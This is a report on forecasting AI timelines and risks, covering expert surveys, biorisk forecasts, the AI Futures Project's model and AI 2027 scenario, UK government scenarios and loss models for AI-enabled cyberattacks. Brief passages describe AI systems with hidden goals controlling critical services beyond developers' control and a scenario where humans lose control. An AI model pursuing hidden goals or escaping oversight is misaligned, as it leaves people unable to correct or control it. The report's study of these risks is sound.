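The median expert thought there was an 80% chance that the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. If it does, the experts' median year was 2050, with a one-in-four chance by 2039. The superforecasters' median was 2047. To count as AGI, AI must outperform a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour.

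Asking a standing panel the same question more than once shows whether its members have changed their minds. FRI asked LEAP twice, nine months apart, how much AI will have changed society by 2040, using a ten-level scale that places credit cards at level 7, electricity at 8 and agriculture at 9. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports that, among the 264 experts and superforecasters who answered both times, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' rose about twice as much, from 7.50 to 7.89.

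### A Delphi study with much higher numbers

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) compared 24 kinds of AI risk, ranging from discrimination to weapons. The MIT-led study involved 272 experts from 37 countries. They gave their first answers in September 2025 and could revise them in October and November. All three rounds were completed by 214 of them. For each risk they knew about, the experts divided 100 percentage points of probability among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, for the five years to September 2030.

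A catastrophic outcome meant more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial losses, or civilisation-scale harm to things such as democracy or privacy. Assuming that governments and companies carried on as usual, the experts on average put the chance of such an outcome at 10% or more for 18 of the 24 risks. They then answered again, assuming that governments and companies took "pragmatic and cost-effective" steps.

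| Risk | Business as usual | With pragmatic mitigation |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities in AI systems | 21.5% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21% | 12% |
| Centralisation of power | 18% | 11% |
| Competitive dynamics (an AI race) | 16.6% | 7% |

With mitigation, environmental harm (12%) and inequality and unemployment (11%) also stayed above 10%, and no risk fell below 5%.

These numbers are far higher than the tournament's 0.35% for 2030, and much of the difference comes from the definition. A million deaths is about 0.01% of humanity, and the financial threshold of $100 billion is lower still. Americans reported nearly $21 billion in losses from cyber-enabled crime to the FBI in 2025, so an expert who added up five years of AI-assisted fraud worldwide could reach that threshold without counting any deaths. Saeri and colleagues raised the financial threshold from $10 billion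 after a pilot because some risks already exceeded that amount every year, and they acknowledge that their thresholds for different harms may not be equally severe.

Definitions may not explain the whole difference between the estimates. LEAP's question also used a $100 billion threshold, and its death threshold was only 50, rather than a million. LEAP's experts gave a 62% chance of such an event by 2050 and, if it happens by then, a one-in-four chance that it comes by 2031. Together, these imply about a 15% chance by 2031 for all kinds of AI-driven event combined, whereas the Delphi experts gave 21.5% to a single category. Some of the Delphi experts may have been thinking of lost privacy or damaged democracy, which the LEAP question left out. The means also matter, because the experts disagreed sharply about the probability of catastrophe, and a few very high answers pull a mean up.

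Adding the percentages together would be a mistake, because one disaster could count under several categories and the researchers never asked for the chance that at least one would occur. The ranking is not very firm either, since the top five risks had average severity scores between 3.44 and 3.49 on a five-point scale. The more useful result is the group of risks that the experts expected to remain serious after mitigation. But Saeri and colleagues deliberately left "pragmatic" steps vague, so each expert imagined a different set of policies, and a government cannot tell from the answers which policy to adopt.

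### The choice of panel and wording

Who answers a survey affects its results. Of the 826 invitations that Saeri and colleagues could track, 163 (20%) led to a completed survey. Other participants nominated themselves. People who worry about AI are probably more willing to spend hours on a survey about its dangers. Each expert also rated only the risks in their own field, which they may think more serious than outsiders do. As few as 34 people rated some risks.

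The tournament had a similar problem. Effective altruism is a movement that has long treated AI as a leading threat to humanity, and 42% of the tournament's experts had attended one of its meetups, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. The gap between the two groups therefore partly reflects the social circles of both. This doesn't show that the experts were wrong, since people may join the movement because they have studied the risk.

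The wording of a question can affect the forecast as much as the choice of who is asked. In the 2023 survey of AI researchers, the median forecast was 2047 for machines outperforming humans at every task, but 2116 for the full automation of labour. Automation also requires businesses to adopt the machines, but 69 years is a long time for adoption, and many respondents probably did not compare their two answers. Sarma and colleagues note that rephrasing a question can shift the answer by 10 to 15 years.

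The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) made a subtle mistake when it reported LEAP's early results. It had asked what percentage of panellists would say, at the end of 2030, that "slow", "moderate" or "rapid" progress best matched events, and it first reported the answers as if they were probabilities of each scenario. But a forecaster might expect a quarter of panellists to choose "rapid" while being almost certain that most would choose something else. That forecaster would answer 25%, even though their probability of rapid progress could be close to zero. FRI corrected its report after outside critics pointed this out, according to the comments under its *Introducing LEAP*.

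*A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's...* (2025) also argues that even the slow scenario describes something close to AGI, which leaves no suitable option for anyone who expects less progress. If so, "slow" in the 2026 results covers everything from stagnation to remarkable progress, and its 1% risk by 2050 is an average over very different outcomes.

### A conditional forecast: AI and epidemics

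FRI's 2025 study of AI-enabled epidemics comes closest to what a government needs, because its questions cover both a warning sign and a response. *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* surveyed 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters and other top generalists. Participants first estimated the chance of a human-caused epidemic in 2028 that killed more than 100,000 people. The median expert said 0.3%.

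The panel then considered 13 scenarios in which tests in early 2026 showed that AI had gained a dangerous capability. The median expert's estimate rose to 1.5% if AI matched the best of five teams of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test, which measures the ability to work out what has gone wrong in a laboratory experiment. The estimate was 1.25% if AI enabled half of non-experts to make live influenza virus.

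For the influenza scenario, the Forecasting Research Institute also asked the experts for an estimate with safeguards in place. They were to assume that companies kept the most capable models' weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) private and protected the models against jailbreaks, tricks that get a model to answer requests it should refuse. They were also to assume that major economies required sellers of synthetic DNA and RNA to screen their customers and orders. With these safeguards, the estimate fell from 1.25% to 0.4%, according to *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*. On the panel's figures, the safeguards would remove about nine tenths of the risk that AI had added.

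Most of the panel expected AI to match the virologists only after 2030. FRI and SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, then had teams of virologists take the test and found that OpenAI's o3 had matched the best team by April 2025, months after the survey. The panel's low baseline depended partly on this timing error. If its medians are treated as one person's beliefs, a risk of 0.3% overall and 1.5% with the capability implies at most a 20% chance that AI would have the capability by early 2026, even assuming no risk without it.

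A later FRI survey suggests that forecasters did not raise their estimates to 1.5% once the capability arrived. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists in the second half of 2025 about a human-caused outbreak in 2028, and the median was again 0.3%. The panel was different, and the question also counted outbreaks that cost $1 trillion. Still, a planner should not assume that people will react to a warning sign as an earlier panel predicted, because they may decide when it comes that it means less than they had thought.

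Parry and colleagues compared a panel's forecasts with the results of a randomised trial by Active Site, a non-profit that evaluates AI in biology. The trial gave 153 novices eight weeks to complete laboratory tasks involved in reconstructing a virus. Some had only the internet, and others also had AI models, a few of which had their biosecurity safeguards removed. The panel's median prediction was that 12% would complete all three core tasks without AI and 27% with it. The results were 6.6% and 5.2%, a difference that could easily be chance. Superforecasters were the most accurate, predicting 8% and 16%, and virologists were the least accurate, predicting 30% and 40%. After seeing the results, the panel lowered its median estimate of outbreak risk from 0.3% to 0.2%.

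The trial used models from mid-2025, so it does not establish what current models can do. The panel said it would put the outbreak risk at 0.7% if a repeat with newer models found that AI raised the success rate from 5% to 25%.

### How accurate the forecasts have been

By 2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had resolved. Participants had badly underestimated AI progress. The table, from the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, gives the probability each group had assigned to what happened.

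| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (knowledge of many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (understanding long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

The experts did better on these four questions, but the two groups were about equally accurate across all the resolved questions. Both groups were too optimistic about climate technology. Direct air capture removed 0.01 million tonnes of carbon dioxide in 2024, against median forecasts of 0.32 million from superforecasters and 0.60 million from experts. The typical participant did not beat two simple rules, one predicting no change and the other a continuation of the current trend. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved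 accuracy by about one standard deviation, but even the median did not clearly beat trend extrapolation.

LEAP's forecasters have since made a similar error. In spring 2026, experts and superforecasters expected the longest 80% time horizon at the end of the year to be about three and a half hours. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR published a figure of three hours and six minutes for Claude Mythos Preview.

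AI has repeatedly reached given test scores sooner than panels predicted, but in the one laboratory trial, panels overestimated how much AI would help people do something dangerous. Planners therefore have good reason to expect capabilities earlier than a panel's median date, but much less reason to raise its estimates of harm.

Short-term accuracy is also a poor guide to who is right about 2100. FRI found no significant correlation between participants' accuracy on the resolved questions and their views on long-term risk, so giving more weight to the best short-term forecasters would not settle the dispute. There were also only four AI questions, and they were closely related. Someone who expected language models to improve quickly would have done well on all four, so getting them all right is closer to one successful prediction than four.

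Forecasts of rare events are harder to judge. The superforecasters gave a 99.99% chance that AI would not kill a tenth of humanity by 2030, and the AI experts gave 99.65%. Their estimates of the risk differed 35-fold, but if no such catastrophe happens by then, the evidence will favour the superforecasters by a factor of only 1.003. Questions about earlier steps can provide much stronger evidence about which group is more accurate. On a question that resolves in 2030, the superforecasters gave a 1% chance that the philosopher Nick Bostrom will say that AGI exists, and the experts gave 9%, so a yes would favour the experts by nine to one. That would be strong evidence about who understood the pace of AI, but weaker evidence about who was right about the danger of AGI.

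## Building models and scenarios of AI progress

A panel's median date for AGI leaves out how AI would get there, so planners cannot tell which new measurements should change it. Forecasters can set out the steps in a quantitative model, which combines measurements and guesses into a range of dates, or in a scenario, which combines them into a sequence of events. The AI Futures Project, founded by Daniel Kokotajlo, who used to work on governance at OpenAI, produces both. Its small staff has revised its timelines model repeatedly since publishing the scenario AI 2027 in April 2025.

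### How the timelines model works

The model needs milestones more precise than "AGI". An *automated coder* is an AI so useful that a leading AI company would rather fire all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. A *superhuman AI researcher* is good enough that the company would rather rely on such AIs alone for research as a whole than on a team of the world's best human researchers without AI. A *top-expert-dominating AI* is better than the best human experts at nearly every cognitive task.

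No company would dismiss its engineers to test whether AI could replace them, so the project tracks measures that should reach a particular level by the time an automated coder arrives. It began with METR's time horizon. The forecaster guesses what horizon an automated coder would have and extrapolates the trend to that level. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026), published in August, added two more measures. One is coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up programmers at AI companies. The other is the leading AI company's revenue, which has so far grown tenfold for every 15-point rise on the Epoch Capabilities Index. Revenue is easier to observe than uplift, but it also depends on profit margins and on how much computing power a company reserves for its customers.

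The model then converts the anchor into *effective compute*, which combines the computing power used in training with improvements in software. If a company trains an AI system with three times as much computing power, and better algorithms halve the amount needed to reach a given level of ability, effective compute has risen sixfold. The forecast then depends on when a company will have enough effective compute for an automated coder.

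The model also includes a feedback loop in which effective compute grows faster as AI does more of the coding. Once coding is fully automated, the main limit is *research taste*, the ability to pick the experiments worth running, which in the model also improves with effective compute. In August the project began accounting for the time a company needs to train a new model before it benefits from better software, which made very fast take-offs less likely.

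Nobody knows the right values for these inputs, so each forecaster gives a range for each one. A computer draws a value from every range, runs the model, records when the milestone occurs, and repeats this many times. The resulting dates form a probability distribution, which the forecasters then adjust by hand. In August, Brendan Halstead thought the model's 70% chance of an automated coder by January 2030 was overconfident, and cut it to 60%. Eli Lifland moved his dates later to allow for mistakes in the model and shortages of training data.

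The three forecasters use the same model but reach different forecasts. Kokotajlo's median date for an automated coder was November 2027, and Lifland's was January 2030. They disagreed much more about how long it might take if progress is slower than expected. Kokotajlo gave a 90% chance by April 2030, while Lifland gave a 90% chance by October 2070.

### Sensitivity to the curve

The assumed shape of the trend can matter as much as the measurements. In spring 2026, METR put Claude Mythos Preview's 80% time horizon at about three hours. Kokotajlo's median guess that spring was that an automated coder would need an 80% horizon of one year, or about 2,000 working hours, which is 9.3 doublings longer. If each doubling takes four months, the horizon reaches one year in May 2029. If the first doubling takes four months and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before, the horizon reaches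 one year in May 2028.

On that second curve, the doubling times (4 months, then 3.6, then 3.24, and so on) add up to 40 months, so the horizon would become infinite in August 2029. An infinite horizon makes some sense, because an AI that could do any task a human can would have one. But a forecaster who picks this kind of curve is assuming that the horizon becomes infinite by some date, and METR has measured too few models to show whether the curve is right. Lifland and colleagues concede that people disagree strongly about how far the trend bends upward, and that this leads to vastly different predictions.

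The project also drew its first published curve incorrectly. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) report in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that coding time horizons had grown at 1.04 times the pace of a central trajectory from the April 2025 model, but at only 0.66 times the pace of the incorrect curve. Progress could therefore have seemed slightly faster than forecast or about a third slower, depending on which curve a reader used.

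One inaccurate input can greatly distort a forecast. An older model, Ajeya Cotra's "biological anchors", estimated when computers would have enough effective compute to match the brain. According to a retrospective quoted in the comments on *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Cotra's model and a later one by Tom Davidson came close on spending and the price of computing power, but they put algorithmic progress at 30% a year when it was nearer 200%. Cotra's figure came mainly from a single paper. Over five years, 30% annual growth multiplies efficiency by about 4, while 200% growth multiplies it by 243.

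### A calculation with coding uplift

In August the project gave coding uplift the most weight of the three anchors. An uplift of 1 means that AI makes no difference, and an uplift of 2 means that programmers work twice as fast. The project extrapolates uplift minus 1, the part that AI adds. If u is today's uplift, D is the doubling time of u − 1, and U is the uplift an automated coder would provide, the wait is:

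T = D × log₂[(U − 1)/(u − 1)]

Kokotajlo's median values were 2 for u, five months for D and 20 for U. The added part must therefore grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.25 doublings, or about 21 months. Counting from August 2026, this puts the arrival of the automated coder in May 2028.

The evidence for these values is thin. METR's follow-up trial with developers found an uplift of between 1.04 and 1.2, which is probably an underestimate. A survey of Anthropic staff in April 2026 gave an average of 4, while one seven months earlier gave 1.25. That rise would mean that the uplift above 1 doubled every two months. The project lengthened this doubling time to about 3.5 months because Mythos Preview, the model in the later survey, was well above Anthropic's long-term trend. Kokotajlo raised his estimate to five months out of respect for colleagues who thought progress was slower. The two surveys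 also measured different things, since the earlier figure is a median for staff chosen for their heavy use of Anthropic's coding tool and the later one is a geometric mean.

The table applies the formula to several values of u and D. The seven-month column is an invented slower case.

| Uplift in August 2026 | Doubling every 3.5 months | Doubling every 5 months | Doubling every 7 months |
|---|---|---|---|
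| 1.2 | July 2028 | May 2029 | June 2030 |
| 2 | November 2027 | May 2028 | February 2029 |
| 4 | May 2027 | September 2027 | March 2028 |

The dates span three years, but raising U from 20 to the full model's median of 32 delays Kokotajlo's date by less than four months. Better surveys and trials of how much AI helps programmers today would therefore narrow the forecast more than further argument about what an automated coder would look like.

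A reader commenting on the AI Futures Project's post raised the more basic objection that AI might achieve nothing without human programmers, however much it speeds them up, in which case no company would fire them. The full model deals with this by assuming that AI will eventually do every coding task. The project calls it unrealistic that humans would always remain better at some important tasks. The project may be right, but the uplift data do not establish this, and a few tasks that are hard to automate could delay the milestone long after uplift had passed 20.

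### How the forecasts moved

| Published | Forecast | Main reasons for the change |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 (AI 2027) | Full coding automation at the start of 2027 in the story; Kokotajlo's own median for the intelligence explosion was 2028 | Starting point |
| December 2025 | Automated coder: late 2029 (Kokotajlo), early 2032 (Lifland) | A new model, with less help from AI before coding is fully automatic |
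| April 2026 | Automated coder: mid-2028 (Kokotajlo), mid-2030 (Lifland) | Faster growth in METR's time horizons; Kokotajlo also cut the horizon he thought necessary from three years to one |
| August 2026 | Automated coder: November 2027 (Kokotajlo), January 2029 (Halstead), January 2030 (Lifland) | New anchors based on uplift and revenue; a comparison of events with AI 2027 |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher: likely in 2027, according to all the authors | METR's report on Anthropic |

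The November change is larger than it looks in the table, because a superhuman AI researcher is a harder milestone than an automated coder. In August, Kokotajlo gave it a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. The November forecast is conditional on nobody deliberately slowing AI development by much. Lifland and colleagues also gave a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028.

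The update rests mostly on the 1.7-fold speed-up due to AI that the forecasters inferred from METR's report. In the August model, even Kokotajlo's version, the most aggressive, gave less than a 4% chance of a speed-up that large by November. They estimate that progress on this measure is now five months ahead of AI 2027. AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) had put full coding automation three to five years later than the previous model did, in large part because the forecasters expected less speed-up from AI before then. If METR's report is right, that revision was too large.

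The authors used several methods to estimate from the speed-up when a superhuman AI researcher would arrive. Extending the recent improvement in research taste in a straight line gives July or September 2027. Anthropic's figures on how much of its research AI can do give late 2027, and staff reports of uplift give mid-2028. Only the full model accounts for AI speeding up research still further. To match METR's finding, the authors kept only the simulation runs in which progress had sped up 1.7-fold by November, and the median date in those runs was February 2027. When they also required a 1.2-fold speed-up in May, the dates moved later.

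February 2027 deserves less weight than the other dates. It rests on the small minority of runs that pass the filter, which have unusual inputs and come from a model whose predictions the evidence has just contradicted. The authors say they couldn't draw strong conclusions about why the model went wrong. They published quickly because they thought the matter urgent, and they warn that the modelling may contain errors, though they think these are very unlikely to overturn their main conclusions. The 1.7 is also uncertain. If the overall speed-up were 1.3, the low end of METR's range, AI's contribution would be only about 1.24, barely above what the authors assume for May.

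In *Quickly, There's No Time*, the blogger Zvi agrees that predicted dates should move earlier, but he puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%. He worries that people are starting to treat superintelligence that year as the baseline. He would reject any plan that needs more time than 2027 allows, as well as any plan that fails if the crucial events happen later.

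In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the technology writer Ramez Naam challenges the forecasts more strongly, by comparing them with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. He found that the tasks AI can complete in real research are far shorter than METR's trend or AI 2027 implies. In OpenAI's data, the length of tasks that AI completes 80% of the time grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than either predicts. Naam attributes the gap to benchmarks made up of tidy tasks that a computer can mark.

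Naam used little or no Anthropic data, because Anthropic has not released comparable figures. METR's report concerns Anthropic and relies on well-specified tasks, so both findings could be correct. The disagreement is about whether AI can automate research by becoming very good at the parts with clear answers, or whether messy work, such as deciding what to try next, will slow the whole process. Similar task-length data from inside Anthropic would help to settle it.

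### Few independent models

In August, Kokotajlo was encouraged that time horizon, uplift and revenue all gave him similar dates for an automated coder. But he chose the inputs for all three, and all three feed into the same model of effective compute. AI Futures Project says that the forecasters tried not to look at the results while choosing inputs, though Lifland had already seen the output of the simple uplift model, and that they may have unconsciously favoured their existing views. The agreement is therefore stronger evidence that Kokotajlo's beliefs are consistent than that they are true.

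Forecasters with different instincts can reach very different answers within the same project. FutureSearch, a forecasting company that co-wrote the timelines forecast behind AI 2027, expected superhuman coders to take about three times as long to arrive as the project's own forecasters expected, according to a Longterm Wiki copy of its later post.

The November alarm also draws on few sources. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) describes METR's report as the most influential new evidence behind a wave of warnings from a small community whose premises remain hotly contested. A planner would learn more from one model built by people outside this community, using different data, than from another adjustment to the existing model.

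### AI 2027 as a scenario

A model can forecast when an automated coder will arrive without specifying who controls it, whether China steals it or what the US president does next. In *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) tried to fill in those details. They wrote the scenario one period at a time, starting with the period up to mid-2025, until they reached an ending, then discarded the draft and started again. They drew on trend extrapolations, war games and comments from experts. They first wrote the race ending, in which humans lose control, then added the slowdown ending to show a more hopeful outcome from roughly the same starting point.

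When a scenario aims for predictive accuracy, as most don't, readers can easily mistake it for a forecast that everything in it will happen. If a scenario has ten steps, each 80% likely given the earlier ones, the whole sequence has only about an 11% chance of happening. Each added detail gives a story another way to be wrong, but vivid detail makes it feel more likely to readers.

When *AI 2027* came out, 2027 was its authors' most likely single year for AGI, but their medians were later. Progress can turn out decades slower than expected but only a year or two faster, so more than half the probability fell after 2027. Scott Alexander, a co-author, suggested in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* that readers treat it as an 80th-percentile fast scenario, with about a one-in-five chance of anything faster. A scenario that fast would have been a sound basis for contingency planning in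 2025 but a poor guide to what was most likely.

Concrete predictions have the advantage that people can check them. In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo graded the story's predictions for 2025. For each quantity they estimated a pace, where 1 means that events kept up with the scenario and 0.5 means that they moved half as fast. For example, the leading company in the story reached a valuation of $500 billion in June 2025, two months after the story was published. OpenAI reached that valuation by October, about six months after publication, so by this measure progress was a third as fast as predicted.

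The authors then averaged the paces by category and got about 65%. A plain average of all the predictions gave 75%, but they considered it a worse indicator. OpenAI's annualised revenue was about $20 billion, slightly above the predicted $18 billion. The best score on SWE-bench Verified, a set of programming problems, rose only from 72% to 74.5% by mid-2025, below the 85% predicted in the scenario.

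By July 2026, with more data, the authors' preliminary estimate was that progress was running at about 75% of the scenario's pace, and in August they gave a range of 70–90%. Some of that rise may come from the choice of predictions, because the August grade left out the mid-2025 benchmark predictions, including the SWE-bench miss. The authors also use the pace to forecast when coding will be fully automated. The scenario takes 1.75 years to reach that point, from April 2025 to the start of 2027. At a constant 75% of that pace, it would take 2.33 years, which gives mid-2027. A constant pace of 90% gives March 2027, and one of 60% gives early 2028.

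The average also hides a low score on the measure that matters most for an intelligence explosion, AI's speed-up of software research. Second Thoughts points out that this speed-up was at only 17% of the predicted level, and that the 65% mainly reflects benchmark scores, data-centre construction and other things with no direct link to what AI can do in practice. Kokotajlo replied that AI companies' revenue, which does reflect real use, had since overtaken the prediction. Kokotajlo and his co-authors had also lowered their estimate of how much AI was helping when the story began, which accounts for part of the shortfall. The critics were right about the grade, but METR's November findings suggest that the speed-up has since caught up with the prediction, at least at Anthropic.

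The story's political predictions have been less accurate. In the story, the Chinese government merges the country's AI projects and gives priority to computing power by mid-2026, which AI Futures Project acknowledges does not seem to have happened. Nardo (2026), in *Forecasting alpha is running out*, similarly finds that the technical predictions in *What 2026 Looks Like*, a scenario Kokotajlo wrote in 2021, held up, but most of the political, geopolitical and cultural ones did not. Governments should therefore be wary of relying on such stories to predict how other governments will behave in a crisis.

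### Five worlds without probabilities

The UK Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030*, published in June 2026, describes five possible worlds without giving their probabilities. It says the real future will probably mix elements of several. The office chose this method because it considers the future of AI a case of deep uncertainty.

The structure dates from 2023, when the office consulted more than 70 experts. It picked five factors that were both important and highly uncertain, and defined two extreme but plausible outcomes for each, which gave 32 possible combinations. The office checked each outcome against every other and discarded combinations that made no sense. The experts then voted for the five they found most varied and informative of the 13 that remained.

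For the 2026 edition, the office rewrote the evidence and the scenarios but kept most of the themes. It also made job losses a separate factor from AI adoption, because businesses can use AI widely without firing many people. The six factors are now capability, distribution and access, security, adoption, labour displacement and global cooperation, each scored from 1 to 5. The scenarios leave out new UK government action so that departments can add their own policies and see what changes.

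Suppose the energy department plans to rely on American AI companies to cut off anyone who uses their models to attack the power grid. Officials could test this plan against each scenario.

| World | Situation by 2030 | What happens to the plan |
|---|---|---|
| Slow Burn | Progress slows, and cyber defences generally keep pace with attacks | It probably works |
| Open Frontier | Progress slows, but freely downloadable models nearly match the best closed ones | It fails, because attackers run models on their own computers |
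| Augmented Growth | AI can do most remote work; allies share safety standards, but compliance is hard to check | It works if the companies follow the standards |
| Transformation Economy | AI replaces many office workers, and Britain depends more on the US | It works as long as the US cooperates |
| Take-Off | AI outperforms experts at virtually everything, and systems with hidden goals control critical services | It fails, because the developers may not control their own systems |

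The department learns from the exercise that it needs a defence that works without the developer's help, such as the ability to run the grid by hand. Its staff can reach that conclusion without agreeing on when AGI will arrive. Comparing Slow Burn with Open Frontier is especially useful because it shows that slow progress alone does not keep a country safe. Both score 1 for capability, but Slow Burn scores 4 for security and Open Frontier only 2.

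Without probabilities, however, the department cannot work out how much to spend on each weakness. Officials may treat the five worlds as equally likely, or prepare for the one they find most comfortable. The department could ask a forecasting panel every few months for the probability of each world, or of early signs that would distinguish them. The worlds overlap, so someone would first have to define them more sharply.

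Other organisations have written similar sets of scenarios. CFG, a European think tank, arranged five futures by the speed of AI progress and by how few organisations control it. The OECD's *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030* describes four, from a slowdown to faster progress. *AI National Security Scenarios*, by Cass-Beggs and da Mota, summarises a workshop that Canada's Privy Council Office co-hosted. A government can compare these sets with its own to find futures it has left out.

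The British scenarios include neither a real stall in AI progress nor an early take-off. Even a score of 1 for capability means AI much more capable than today's. The office also generally assumes that more capable AI leads to wider use, although it accepts that laws, costs or public distrust could prevent this. AI that outperforms experts at virtually all cognitive tasks appears only from 2029, whereas the AI Futures Project now gives a 35–65% chance of something very similar before 2028. The office wrote its scenarios months before METR's report and need not accept the project's numbers, but a department that wants to test its plans against an early take-off will have to change the date itself.

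## Estimating losses and setting thresholds

A scenario can show the energy department that its plan would fail, but not how likely the failure is or how much it would cost. An insurer needs both figures to set a premium, and a regulator needs them to decide whether a company may release a model. Risk modellers estimate them by breaking the scenario into steps.

### From a scenario to an expected loss

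Suppose criminals want to black out a town. They must get into the electricity company's office network (25% of attempts succeed), cross from there to the network that controls the equipment (20%) and disable the equipment (20%). Each figure is the chance of success once the earlier steps have worked, so the chance that the whole attack succeeds is 0.25 × 0.2 × 0.2, or 1%. If AI doubles the chance of getting in, it doubles the overall chance to 2%. But if the criminals already got in 90% of the time, AI that made this step certain to succeed would raise their overall chance by only a ninth.

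With 20 attempts a year, raising each attempt's chance of success, p, from 1% to 2% raises the expected number of successes from 0.2 to 0.4. The chance of at least one success, 1 − (1 − p)²⁰, rises from about 18% to 33%.

The modeller then assigns a range of losses to successful attacks. In this invented case, nine in ten cost $100 million and the tenth costs $10 billion, so the average is $1.09 billion. AI therefore raises the expected annual loss from $218 million to $436 million. Two years in three would still pass without any loss, but the chance of at least one $10 billion attack in a year rises from about 2% to 4%. An insurer that set aside only the expected annual loss could not pay for an attack of that size.

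The table starts from the case with AI and varies one input at a time.

| Input varied | Range | Chance of at least one success | Expected annual loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 33% | $436 million |
| Attempts a year | 10 to 40 | 18% to 55% | $218 million to $872 million |
| Chance of success | 1% to 4% | 18% to 56% | $218 million to $872 million |
| Share of successes that cost $10 billion | 1% to 20% | 33% | $80 million to $832 million |

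Doubling the number of attempts, the chance of success or the average loss doubles the expected loss, so the input the modeller knows least about adds the most uncertainty to the estimate. Here that input is the share of attacks that are very costly. This share doesn't affect the chance of a blackout, so a minister who wants to know whether one will happen should fund research on attempts and success rates instead.

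The expected loss is $20 million if every input takes its lowest value and $3.3 billion if every input takes its highest. Both combinations are unlikely, so modellers sample each input from its range, as the AI Futures Project does for its timelines, and report a summary such as the band that contains 90% of the results.

The calculation also assumes that the attempts succeed or fail independently. Suppose instead that all the targets use the same control software, and that in one year out of 50, attackers find a flaw that lets all 20 attacks succeed. The expected number of successes is still 0.4 a year, but the chance of any success in a given year falls from 33% to 2%. When the attacks do succeed, the 20 blackouts together cost almost $22 billion on average. An insurer can spread independent losses across its customers, but it may not survive a year in which they all claim.

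### Published models of AI-enabled cyberattack

*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025), from the AI risk management non-profit SaferAI, models nine kinds of attack, from amateur phishing to espionage by the most capable states. Each model multiplies the number of attackers, the attempts each makes in a year, the chance of success and the damage per success. The baseline figures come mostly from incidents that happened before criminals widely used AI. The researchers then asked how each figure would change if attackers had an AI able to solve a given problem on one of two hacking benchmarks.

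Nine cybersecurity experts gave estimates for one scenario, a ransomware attack on a small company. A full set could include up to 50 estimates per expert, each with a range and reasons. For the other eight scenarios, the researchers had Claude Sonnet 4.5 play five invented experts, and one human expert checked for implausible values.

With the best AI of late 2025, expected losses rose in seven of the nine scenarios, most of all in phishing. No single factor drove the increase across scenarios. Losses fell for state espionage and for ransomware against large companies. Claude's explanations included the possibility that AI tools hinder skilled attackers, but part of the fall is an artefact of Claude's estimates, which often had narrower and more symmetrical ranges than the baseline. This removed some of the rare, very large values and lowered the average.

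In the one scenario that both humans and Claude estimated, the humans expected a much larger increase, in some cases more than ten times as large. The other eight results may therefore be too low. But the models assume that attackers have unrestricted access to the AI, which raises the estimates. Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact numbers for decisions. The models are more useful for finding where experts disagree, such as over the number of attackers or the damage each one does.

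Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, used a similar method to estimate the cost of releasing one very capable model. They started from an estimate that cybercrime costs the world $500 billion a year, with a 90% interval from $100 billion to $1 trillion. They estimated that attackers would add $67.9 billion a year to that cost if any customer could use a model as capable as Claude Mythos Preview. About 73% of the increase came from phishing, email fraud against businesses and common malware.

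On these figures, keeping the added harm below $1 billion a year would require safeguards that cut attackers' effective access to about 1.5% of what a public release gives them. This target is less certain than it looks because it depends directly on the baseline estimate. It would be about 7% with a $100 billion baseline and 0.7% with a $1 trillion baseline. Anterola and colleagues also chose the values for different kinds of release without data, and left out AI's help to defenders. If defenders used AI to prevent three quarters of the added phishing, fraud and common malware, the total would drop to $30.7 billion. Their firmest conclusion is that a public release would add more than $1 billion a year in harm anywhere in the baseline interval.

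Researchers could not produce even a rough figure for biological weapons because there have been too few sophisticated modern attacks to check experts' estimates against. Breaking the path to an attack into stages still shows planners what to watch. AI already helps a great deal with planning, but physical work and hands-on skill remain the main obstacles. Better laboratory results with AI's help would therefore be a more serious warning than another high score on a knowledge test.

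### Writing catastrophes and pricing them

A model can only add up events that somebody thought to include. *Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way to find more of these events, based on terrorism insurance. American insurers have to estimate their losses from attacks that have never happened. One official request describes a car bomb at a named street corner in Atlanta, at 11 on a Tuesday morning, with 100 pounds of TNT, 15,000 curies of radioactive caesium and a light wind blowing north-east. From this, an insurer can work out which of its customers are in the contaminated area and add up the property damage, lost business and medical costs.

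In the proposed procedure, an agency writes a detailed scenario of an AI catastrophe. A separate group of underwriters, who price risks for insurers, estimates its probability over a set period and the loss if it happens. The agency adds the result to a running total, publishes it with the scenario, and then writes another scenario. If scenario k has a yearly frequency λₖ and an average loss ξₖ, the imagined catastrophes add Σλₖξₖ to the expected annual loss. An analyst who relies only on past events misses most of that sum.

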